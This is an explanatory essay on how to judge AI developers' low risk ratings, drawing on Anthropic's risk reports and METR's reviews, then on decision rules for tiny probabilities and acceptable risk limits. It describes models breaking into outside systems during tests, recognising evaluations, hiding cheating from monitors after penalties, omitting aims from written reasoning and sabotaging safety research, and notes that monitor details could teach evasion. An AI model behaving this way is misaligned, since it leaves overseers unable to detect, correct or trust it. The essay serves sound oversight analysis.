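Numbers do not help much if each grade covers too wide a range. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that assigns a grade such as "low" or "medium" to each combination of a probability band and a harm band. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a table can give very different risks the same grade and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

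Suppose a matrix calls probabilities from 0.01% to 1% "low" and those from 1% to 10% "medium", and puts every disaster that kills between 1 million and 100 million people in one band of harm:

| Risk | Probability | Deaths | Grade | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 2 million | Low | 400 |
| B | 0.9% | 90 million | Low | 810,000 |
| C | 1.1% | 1.1 million | Medium | 12,100 |

A and B have the same grade, although B's expected harm is about 2,000 times greater. C has a higher grade than B, but its expected harm is less than a sixtieth of B's. Cox found that matrices can be worse than random choice when more harmful events are less likely. AI risks probably follow that pattern, since extinction is less likely than a costly accident.

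Wide bands also hide trends. If "low" covers a hundredfold range and the risk doubles with each report, seven consecutive reports could all rate it "low" while it grows 64-fold.

Anthropic's reports don't use a formal matrix, but they have the same problem because they combine graded probabilities with graded harms. Mowshowitz noticed another problem in the August report, caused by adding grades together. The total includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic grades as low. A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating could not have been "very low", whatever the evidence about the other parts. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the evidence might support "very low", and attributed the higher rating to its increased uncertainty.

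Giving each part a range for its expected harm would make this easier to sort out, because ranges, unlike grades, can be added. Narrower bands would also help. The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues uses probability bands that may span one order of magnitude, so a hundredfold increase in a probability would at least change its band.

### Finding nothing when detection is weak

A clean record lowers the probability of a problem only to the extent that someone would have noticed the problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model sometimes attempts sabotage. If its monitors would catch a saboteur 90% of the time, a clean record reduces the probability to

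(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If they would catch one only 20% of the time, the probability after the same clean record is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%

The developer could write "we found no evidence of sabotage" in either case.

In August, Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably catch a misaligned model at least once before the model could do catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz replied that the company had overlooked unintended internet access in its own tests, and the resulting break-ins, until it searched 141,006 runs after the events at OpenAI, and asked, "So, are you sure you would notice?" Mowshowitz also doubted that dangerous misalignment would look different from the minor misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate. If the two looked alike, monitors could flag many attempts without anyone recognising them as dangerous.

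In March, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about detection. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more like it. It also thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment's results. METR said that public use had brought no major incidents, which was true as far as anyone knew at the time. But an early version of the same model had broken into a real company's systems during a test in January, and Anthropic did not discover this until August.

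Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automated filters, that Anthropic uses against chemical and biological weapons. When the company disclosed the gap in August, it also rated the risk from known types of these weapons as more severe than before.

A developer can measure how well its auditors detect flaws by giving them models with known flaws. Anthropic cited such experiments in 2025 as support for its audits. METR thought the experiments had been too easy, because the planted behaviours were broad, common, surprising and easy to trigger. The experiments therefore provided little information about whether auditors would find a rare or sophisticated flaw.

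METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on deliberately misaligned models or known incidents, and that it collect and document incidents more thoroughly. METR considered testing the monitors itself on its own collection of recorded misbehaviour, but dropped the idea because the behaviours did not closely match what Anthropic was monitoring for. By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report included an appendix with evaluations of its monitoring and a description of the monitoring's limitations.

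### Several claims that rest on one assumption

Most of the claims in the August report depend on the assumption that the models lack strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now. But the evidence comes from tests, which a model with such capabilities might recognise.

Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. A model could have this kind of misalignment only if the developer's tests and monitors had missed it. An analyst estimating how well the safeguards would work therefore has to assume that oversight has been failing for some time, and expect less of it than usual.

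METR found a similar weakness in the 2025 pilot report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It used this claim to support the conclusions that the model had not fooled the alignment assessment and that monitors would have noticed signs of a dangerous aim. METR mostly accepted the claim about complex tasks. But recognising a test, or leaving an aim out of the written reasoning, may be simple enough for a model to do by something like instinct. Two of the three significant issues METR raised concerned this gap in the argument.

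Training could produce such an instinct if it penalised models for writing down misaligned thoughts. METR therefore sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that no such penalties had applied to the models' written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR still considered the danger small, because it thought Opus 4 was not capable enough to exploit the gap. The problem persisted, and Mowshowitz lists among the disclosures in the August 2026 report that models' reasoning was exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

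METR also described how Opus 4 might have learned to hide misbehaviour. During training, Anthropic penalised the model for cheating that it detected. This discourages cheating, but it also rewards cheating that nobody catches. Anthropic's evidence against hidden cheating was that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had declined at the same rate as detected cheating in its code. Anthropic expected the mentions to decline faster if the model had been learning to hide what it did. METR replied that this was weak evidence because nobody knew how the two rates should compare in a model that was learning to hide its cheating.

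A developer can reduce this problem by stating which evidence its conclusion depends on most. METR criticised the pilot report for not making clear which findings would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently. Developers also need to test the shared assumption separately. For instance, METR suggested training a model to distinguish tests from real use. If even that model did badly, a developer could be more confident that its ordinary models were not recognising tests without saying so.

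### Treating a list of pathways as complete

Anthropic's analysis of eight pathways supports a low overall rating only if other pathways add little risk. The company claims separately that they do, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient" in the August report, and bases this largely on its staff's search for further pathways. In 2025 METR accepted that low risk across the pilot's nine pathways indicated low risk overall. Mowshowitz rejects the same inference for the August report.

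Mowshowitz reasons that a developer prepares for the dangers it has listed, so safeguards that would work against all eight are only weak evidence of protection against a ninth. Similarly, a student who has already seen the exam questions may do badly on new ones. A fairer test would use dangers the developer had not planned for.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was such a case for the industry. Most of Anthropic's pathways describe a model that deliberately undermines something. Mowshowitz argues that most of what went wrong at OpenAI was incidental harm by models pursuing other ends, including accidental damage to OpenAI's training process. The effects could closely resemble those of deliberate sabotage, but someone looking for a saboteur might not think to look for them.

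The listed pathways can also be too narrow. METR noted that the pilot report focused on how a model might interfere with the execution of safety research, such as by slowing experiments. A model that advises a research team could do as much damage by steering it towards the wrong questions. METR's third significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions some pathways would require, chiefly sabotaging particular safety research and corrupting training data. METR thought 2025 models might already be capable of such sabotage if a developer took no precautions.

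One way to check a list is to have outsiders write their own without seeing it. Biologists use the overlap between two samples to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same calculation works here. If a developer lists 8 pathways, outsiders list 9, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

(8 × 9) / 6 = 12

The two teams have found 11 different pathways out of an estimated 12, so about one is missing. If they had only 3 pathways in common, they would have found 14 out of an estimated 24, with 10 still missing. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to think of. Both teams will tend to miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher.

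### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer show which is more capable. If the hardest task in a test takes a skilled person eight hours, a model that completes every task might fail at tasks that take nine hours, or it might manage ones that take nine hundred. A high score on an easy test therefore can't show that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the way a low score on a hard test can.

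METR anticipated this problem in October 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic develop ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. By August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported that its task-based tests had begun to "saturate" and that it was less confident in its rating for automated research, though it nevertheless rated that risk as low.

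Without good tests, developers have to use less direct evidence, such as staff surveys, and METR's May review shows how weak such evidence can be. Different measures can also suggest different sizes of improvement. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2, the internal model in the August report, was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of normal progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Someone who saw only the first figure would probably conclude that little had changed.

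METR recommended that the surveys have more participants, finer answer options and better framing, and that other evidence be used to give earlier warning of progress. It also suggested that Anthropic predict its models' performance in advance. If a model then did much better than predicted, Anthropic would know that it understood the model poorly, even if the score was still below the level it considered dangerous.

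When a test no longer sets an upper limit on what a model can do, the developer should stop counting it as evidence of inability. The rating might stay the same if other evidence is strong enough. Otherwise the risk estimate should widen and usually rise, because nothing now rules out the dangerous abilities that the test once did.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Developers often say in advance which abilities would require stronger precautions. Such a threshold is most useful when a model is close to it, but that is also when the developer has the strongest incentive to change it.

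The August report includes new wording for two of Anthropic's thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found the new AI research threshold harder to understand than the old version but acceptable. The weapons threshold depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other ways a model might help someone make such a weapon.

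At the time, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but did not think it was doubling the pace. In November, METR examined the same period with extensive access to non-public data. It thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Crossing such a threshold is a reason to take more care, but does not mean that a catastrophe is likely.

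The timing does not show that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid crossing a threshold. Early thresholds are often vague, and a developer may learn that one measures the wrong thing. Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, because otherwise nobody would dare make them strict. But changing a threshold when a model is about to cross it should require much stronger evidence than companies now demand, and they should sometimes honour a threshold even when they think the case "should not count". Mowshowitz expects AI companies to treat their thresholds as guides to judgement rather than binding commitments.

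A developer that changes a threshold could assess its current models against the old and new versions and publish both results, so readers would know whether the change had affected the outcome. The developer could also apply the new version only to models it has not yet trained, which would remove much of the incentive to adjust the wording for a particular release.

#### The Challenger disaster

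The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said around 1 in 100 and managers around 1 in 100,000, he reported in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

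*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. At the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. At 1 in 100,000, it was 0.025%, nearly 900 times lower. The 24 earlier successes could not have settled the disagreement, because even at the engineers' estimate there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed.

Past failures supported the higher estimate. Feynman cited a study of almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 of which had failed, or about 1 in 24. Better parts and more careful preparation could reduce that rate, but Feynman saw no basis for an estimate of 1 in 100,000. The shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

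NASA's standards had also slipped. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any such damage. On one flight, the gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only if the damage were three times as deep, so officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is the margin left when nothing goes wrong, and that any unexpected damage was a sign that nobody understood the seals. But each safe return had made it easier to approve the next flight with the same fault.

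When a model misbehaves and nothing terrible follows, AI developers may similarly decide that the behaviour is tolerable because the last model did the same. The comparison with the shuttle is limited because engineers had a long record of rocket failures to draw on, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. That lack of evidence makes a very low estimate more doubtful. The shuttle case also shows why it is useful to ask the people who work on a system for their own estimates, in private and apart from the official rating.

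### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Public readers have to take some of a risk report on trust, because developers withhold commercial secrets and details that could help people misuse their models. In 2025 Anthropic left out details of how it filtered training data, trained its models and planned its research. METR saw the full version and thought the redactions were reasonable. Only a few mattered to its assessment, and these concerned how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1.

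Even a reviewer with access may not be able to check everything. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computation. To check the company's answers to its checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. Anthropic has not allowed METR to publish those answers.

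The developer may also control the review. Anthropic could redact any part of the October 2026 review or veto its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments and did not alter their conclusions. A veto can still distort the public record, because readers might never learn of the reviews that a developer blocked. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything redacted. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

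More access for reviewers does not solve the whole problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should be able to judge the evidence for themselves instead of relying on a reviewer's overall verdict. Cotra took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident but was expressing a personal view. The essay identifies three benefits of publishing the evidence:

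- Companies could learn from each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy and test them. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share such details privately.
- Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but would gain much less than company employees from faster development.
- Readers could judge the reviewers. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it was competent or too friendly to the company.

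Cotra also thinks it is too early to focus on verifying developers' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or disprove. A risk rating of "low" is an example. A reviewer could do more by investigating specific questions, such as whether a model can tell tests from real use, and publishing the results.

Full openness has drawbacks. METR judged that publishing the details redacted in the cases it examined in 2025 would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm. Detailed descriptions of monitors might also end up in the training data of future models, which could then learn how to avoid them. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Still, most of the weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments have nothing to do with secrets. The company could publish a numerical range for "low", the number of survey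 respondents and the share of planted failures its monitors caught, all without revealing how it trains its models.

### Questions to ask about a low rating

- What range of probabilities or expected harm does the rating stand for, and how much could the risk grow before the rating changed?
- If the misbehaviour had occurred, how likely is it that someone would have noticed, and how did the developer measure that?
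- Which single assumption, if false, would do the most damage to the argument, and what would the rating be then?
- Who looked for pathways missing from the list, and had they already seen it?
- Could the tests still have produced a result that would have raised the rating?
- Has the developer changed a threshold or definition since its last report, and what would the old version have shown?
- Which evidence did independent reviewers see that the public cannot, and could the developer have stopped them from publishing?
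- Do the people who work on the models give similar estimates when asked in private?

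## Whether to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm

Even a well-supported low rating doesn't settle how much to spend on precautions. The standard approach is to choose the action with the lowest expected harm, after allowing for its cost. Few people object to this for ordinary risks, but when the probability is tiny and the harm enormous, it can lead to actions that almost everyone finds absurd.

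### The case for expected harm

The main argument for the rule is that it usually gives better results over many decisions. Suppose a charity can either save one person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200. The gamble saves two people on average, but 99 times in 100 it saves nobody. Over 1,000 such choices with independent results, always taking the certain option saves 1,000 people. Always gambling saves 2,000 on average and has about a 93% chance of saving more than 1,000. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues more generally that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value every time, once they consider the whole series of decisions.

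The rule also fits how people treat many small risks. Quiggin (2018) notes in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of up to 5%, and that this range includes most of the dangers people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in any given year.

The argument from repetition weakens as the probability falls. If each gamble had a one in a trillion chance of success, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail, however large the prize. The argument is also weak for human extinction, because no later decisions could make up for one bad result.

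### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But a few symbols are enough to describe a number of deaths so large that, even multiplied by the tiny chance that the threat is real, it outweighs every other consideration. Someone who strictly minimised expected harm would therefore pay.

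Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with a promise instead of a threat. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day, and offers to repay it by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which comes to

1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) = 100 expected happy days

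Pascal can't find a mistake in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet. Assigning a lower probability to the mugger's promise would not have protected him, because the mugger could have promised more.

One reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Pascal reasons this way earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offers only money. This defeats the mugging only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and Yudkowsky could not find a convincing reason why it always should. Another reply is that the stranger is just as likely to kill people if paid, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because with stakes this large even a tiny difference between them would decide the matter. Yudkowsky left the problem unsolved, but would rather doubt their own understanding of rationality than pay.

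### The dismal theorem

A similar problem can arise when nobody is making threats. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considered risks with a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid, because a limited record can't show how often the most extreme events happen. The paper's "dismal theorem" shows that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from such risks has no finite value, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

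Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, identifies two crucial assumptions:

- The harm to people's well-being grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
- The probability of ever-lower consumption falls too slowly to offset the growing harm.

In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density at a very low level of consumption c is proportional to cᵏ, and the harm is proportional to c¹⁻ᵅ. A smaller k means a fatter tail, and a larger α means a stronger aversion to loss. The expected loss is finite only if k + 2 − α is greater than zero. Two of Nordhaus's examples show what happens with each further tenfold fall in consumption:

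| | α = 2.5, k = 1.5 | α = 3.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 316 times lower | 100 times lower |
| Harm | About 32 times greater | About 316 times greater |
| Contribution to expected loss | A tenth as large | About 3.2 times as large |
| Total expected loss | Finite | Infinite |

Nordhaus doubts both assumptions. If harm had no limit, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. To test the assumption about the tail, he examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found that severe declines were too rare to trigger the theorem, unless people were more averse to risk than they normally seem to be. Those declines came from events such as wars and commodity price shocks, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that could end civilisation.

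Weitzman had expected critics to put a limit on the harm. This removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the limit. Suppose a society values its survival at L times its current consumption, and the chance of a catastrophe that ends all life is p. In Weitzman's model, with a typical degree of risk aversion, the share of its consumption that the society would give up to remove the risk is

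L × p / (1 + L × p)

For a 0.5% risk and an L of 1,000, this is about 83%, the figure Weitzman gives. It would be 33% if L were 100, and 98% if L were 10,000. Nobody knows the right value of L for a civilisation.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes but considered climate change more worrying. In the published version of the critique, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

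### One example for five rules

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance that misaligned AI kills all 8 billion people. In one case the chance is 0.1%, and tests and past incidents support that figure. In the other it is one in a trillion, and the only evidence for it is a stranger's claim.

At 0.1%, the safeguard prevents 0.0005 × 8 billion, or 4 million, expected deaths at a cost of $2,500 each. At one in a trillion it prevents 0.004 expected deaths, at $2.5 trillion each. Expected harm therefore gives a sensible answer in both cases, because the number of people alive limits the harm. Other rules give different answers:

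| Rule | At 0.1% | At one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected harm | Buy the safeguard | Do not buy it |
| Ignore any chance below 1 in 10,000 | Buy, unless someone divides the risk into smaller ones | Do not buy |
| Maximin: choose the option with the best worst case | No preference | No preference |
| Strong precautionary principle: act against any possible grave harm | Buy | Buy |
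| Ambiguity aversion: give extra weight to unknown odds | Buy, and pay more if the odds are uncertain | May buy, because so little is known |

### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. According to the online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 to solve a puzzle about gambling. Monton points out that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor for no good reason. They live only once, so they don't have time for the long shots to pay off.

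Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that this argument works better for one person's own life than for morality, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of a vast number of people. Long shots that would never succeed for one of them may succeed for the group.

A more practical problem is that dividing a risk into enough parts can put every part below the cutoff. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If there are 20,000 equally likely results, a player who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would ignore every result and see no reason to play, although the average prize is about $10,000 and the most anyone can lose is $1.

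The same can happen with the 0.1% risk from AI. If an analyst splits it into 20 equally likely pathways, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance, and the cutoff removes them all. Splitting a constant annual risk into weeks, or dividing an industry's risk among many developers, has the same effect. The natural fix is to apply the cutoff to the total chance of a result that bad or worse. But somebody still has to decide which developers and what period the total covers, and a company that wants to avoid a costly safeguard will prefer a narrow definition.

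The level of the cutoff is also hard to justify. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, which suggests that intuition sets the cutoff far too high. Rethink Priorities gives a better reason for having a cutoff in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, arguing that evidence is often too coarse to give a definite probability for a very unlikely event. This is a fair objection to a figure like one in a trillion, but the same evidence may also be too coarse to show that the true risk is below the cutoff. Weitzman also objects that an imprecise probability is not the same as zero.

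### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin compares only the worst possible result of each option and ignores probability. It is too weak in the example, where extinction is possible with or without the safeguard, because it gives no reason to adopt a safeguard that would prevent 4 million expected deaths. It would be too demanding if the safeguard removed the risk entirely, because it would then favour the safeguard whatever its drawbacks, short of extinction, even if the risk were one in a trillion.

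A mild form of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for inaction, which is compatible with minimising expected harm. A strong form requires action against any possible grave harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too, so the strong form, applied consistently, forbids both a risky activity and the precaution against it.

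Suppose the AI safeguard delays a new medicine and 100,000 people die as a result. If the risk from AI is 0.1%, the safeguard still prevents 40 times as many expected deaths as it causes. Below a risk of 1 in 40,000, it causes more expected deaths than it prevents. Someone who looked only at the worst case would miss this. A precaution can also move a risk elsewhere, for example if a careful developer slows down and a careless one takes the lead.

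Sunstein accepts focusing on the worst case only when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it does not require very large sacrifices or create comparable dangers. The worst outcome of AI misalignment is clearly catastrophic. Whether anyone can assign probabilities to the outcomes is disputed, but if the estimates are meaningless, as some critics believe, Sunstein's conditions give them more reason to support inexpensive precautions, not a reason to do nothing. Whether the sacrifice is small enough depends on the precaution. A safeguard costing $10 billion, about 0.01% of the world's annual output, could easily qualify, while a permanent ban on advanced AI might not.

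### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike unknown odds. They would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, and they still prefer the 50-50 urn when betting on black. No single probability for the unknown urn can justify both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice.

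One way to account for ignorance about a probability is to take a weighted average of the lowest and highest plausible values, with more weight on the worse one. Suppose the risk from AI is somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, and a government puts three-quarters of the weight on the higher figure. It would then act as if the risk were about 0.75%. Halving that risk would prevent about 30 million expected deaths, compared with 4 million for halving a well-established risk of 0.1%.

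This rule makes Pascal's mugging harder to resist, because the claims with the least evidence have the widest probability ranges. Suppose nobody can rule out that the stranger's one-in-a-trillion probability is really one in a million. With the same weights, the safeguard would prevent about 3,000 expected deaths at around $3.3 million each. Many governments would consider that good value, but nearly all of it comes from not knowing the probability. The weights are also arbitrary, and the rule should apply equally to precautions with unknown side effects. Weitzman thinks a separate rule may be unnecessary for open-ended catastrophes, since uncertainty about how bad they could be already raises the expected loss.

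### The price of refusing long shots

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any modest certain benefit. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) states the equivalent for harm, that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Wilkinson agrees that fanaticism sounds absurd but argues that rejecting it has worse consequences.

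One of the arguments starts with saving one life for certain. Most people would exchange this for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives. They would then accept a probability lower by another one part in a million if the number of lives became vastly larger. Each exchange seems like an improvement. But after about 28 million of them, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. If every exchange was an improvement, this final gamble must be better than saving one life for certain.

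To avoid this result, a person has to refuse one of the exchanges and hold that, there, no number of extra lives could make up for a minute fall in probability. Wilkinson concedes that some people will readily accept this. One of his further arguments concerns people who avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how good the world can be, so that each extra life counts for less as the total grows. Whether a gamble is worth taking could then depend on how many good lives there have already been, so a government deciding on an AI safeguard would have reason to research how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt.

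Fanaticism also has serious problems. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that it would in practice commit people to pursuing tiny probabilities of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. Both positions therefore have implications that few people can accept, and no rule avoids all of them.

### Whether AI misalignment is a Pascal's mugging

Governments and insurers routinely act on annual risks of around 1% or 0.1%, and any cutoff high enough to exclude risks of that size would also exclude most car crashes. If the risk of AI catastrophe is that large, critics who dismiss concern about it as a Pascal's mugging are mistaken. The online essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects to using the term for every argument about low probabilities and high stakes, since the original puzzle concerns probabilities far smaller than 0.1%.

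The evidence also differs. The mugger's claim rests on the mugger's word, and the mugger can raise the stakes at will. Researchers have described specific ways in which misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, and have recorded smaller failures of the kind those pathways would need. This does not show that the risk is as high as 0.1%, but it does mean that new evidence can raise or lower the estimate, whereas nothing the mugger's victim could learn that night would settle the matter. Deaths also cannot exceed the number of people alive, so the expected toll is finite, unlike the expected loss in the dismal theorem.

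The objections are strong if the risk is one in a trillion and nobody has evidence for it. Any case for action then depends on claiming a larger harm, and someone who accepts it has no principled way to reject the next claim of an even larger one. But a developer's claim that its own risk is this small still needs scrutiny because, as the discussion of argument failure showed, the chance of a mistake in the safety argument may be far greater than the calculated risk.

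Across a wide range between these cases, the answer depends on what a precaution costs. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large benefit. At a probability of one in a million, the $10 billion safeguard would prevent 4,000 expected deaths for $2.5 million each, which is reasonable value. A $10 trillion safeguard with the same effect would cost $2.5 billion per expected death prevented.

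Dividing a safeguard's benefit among its contributors can make a substantial risk look like a Pascal's mugging. If 10 million people each paid $1,000 towards the safeguard, and each payment bought an equal share of the reduction in extinction risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, each person would reduce the risk by only 1 in 20 billion. A donor who ignores probabilities that small would see no reason to pay. But if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would fund a safeguard that prevents 4 million expected deaths. This is another form of slicing, and a reason to apply any probability cutoff to the project as a whole.

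### Present and future people

The calculations so far count only people alive now, and they already support substantial precautions. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the $10 billion safeguard is worth buying whenever the risk is above about 1 in 4 million. The earlier break-even figure of 1 in 27,500 was higher because it was based on a much lower value per life. Someone who rejects every argument about the distant future can therefore still support the safeguard when the risk is 0.1%.

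Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years. About 100 trillion people would then live in the future. If each of their lives counts as much as a present one, the results change as follows:

| Risk that the $10 billion safeguard halves | Cost per life, present people only | Cost per life, future people included |
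|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,500 | About 20 cents |
| One in a million | $2.5 million | About $200 |
| One in a trillion | $2.5 trillion | About $200 million |

Counting future people can justify much more expensive safeguards. At a probability of 0.1%, a $10 trillion safeguard would cost $2.5 million per life if we count only people alive today, but about $200 per life if we include future people. Counting them can also change whether a precaution is worth its side effects. If a safeguard delays medicines, the immediate deaths count for much less beside trillions of future lives. But if the safeguard also raises the chance of extinction in another way, the number of future people doesn't help us decide whether to use it, because it multiplies both risks equally.

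Philosophers dispute whether future people should count in this way. Some think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody, so extinction mainly harms those who die. Others see no reason why a life should matter less because it comes later. The dispute matters less for a catastrophe that people survive under the lasting control of AI systems, since future generations would then exist and might suffer.

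Large numbers of future people also bring back the problems of tiny probabilities. With 10³⁰ possible future lives instead of 100 trillion, a one in a trillion risk of extinction would outweigh almost any present concern. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) moves the mugging to a pub, where a stranger asks for a pint by appealing to the tiny chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future. That chance is realistic, unlike magic powers. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the expected value of humanity's whole future may be undefined, for mathematical reasons similar to those behind the dismal theorem. If so, someone who ranks actions only by their total expected value could never rank one real option above another.

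## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, whatever rule people use for small probabilities. A risk limit is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which an activity must stop or change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use such limits. A company estimates the risk of a planned activity, and if the estimate exceeds the limit, the company adds safeguards and estimates again.

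A company has to set the limit before it builds a product, because afterward it has strong reasons to find the product's risk acceptable. Setting the limit early doesn't remove this temptation entirely, since the company can still produce a low estimate of the risk.

### Limits in other industries

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986, eleven years after WASH-1400 gave it a way to estimate how often accidents happen. The nuclear figures below come from the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The aircraft figures come from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for manufacturers. The British figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, in which the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how it makes decisions.

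| Regulator | Event | Limit or goal |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| NRC | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| NRC | Large release before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| FAA | Any one type of system failure that would kill several people | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
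| HSE | Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| HSE | Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
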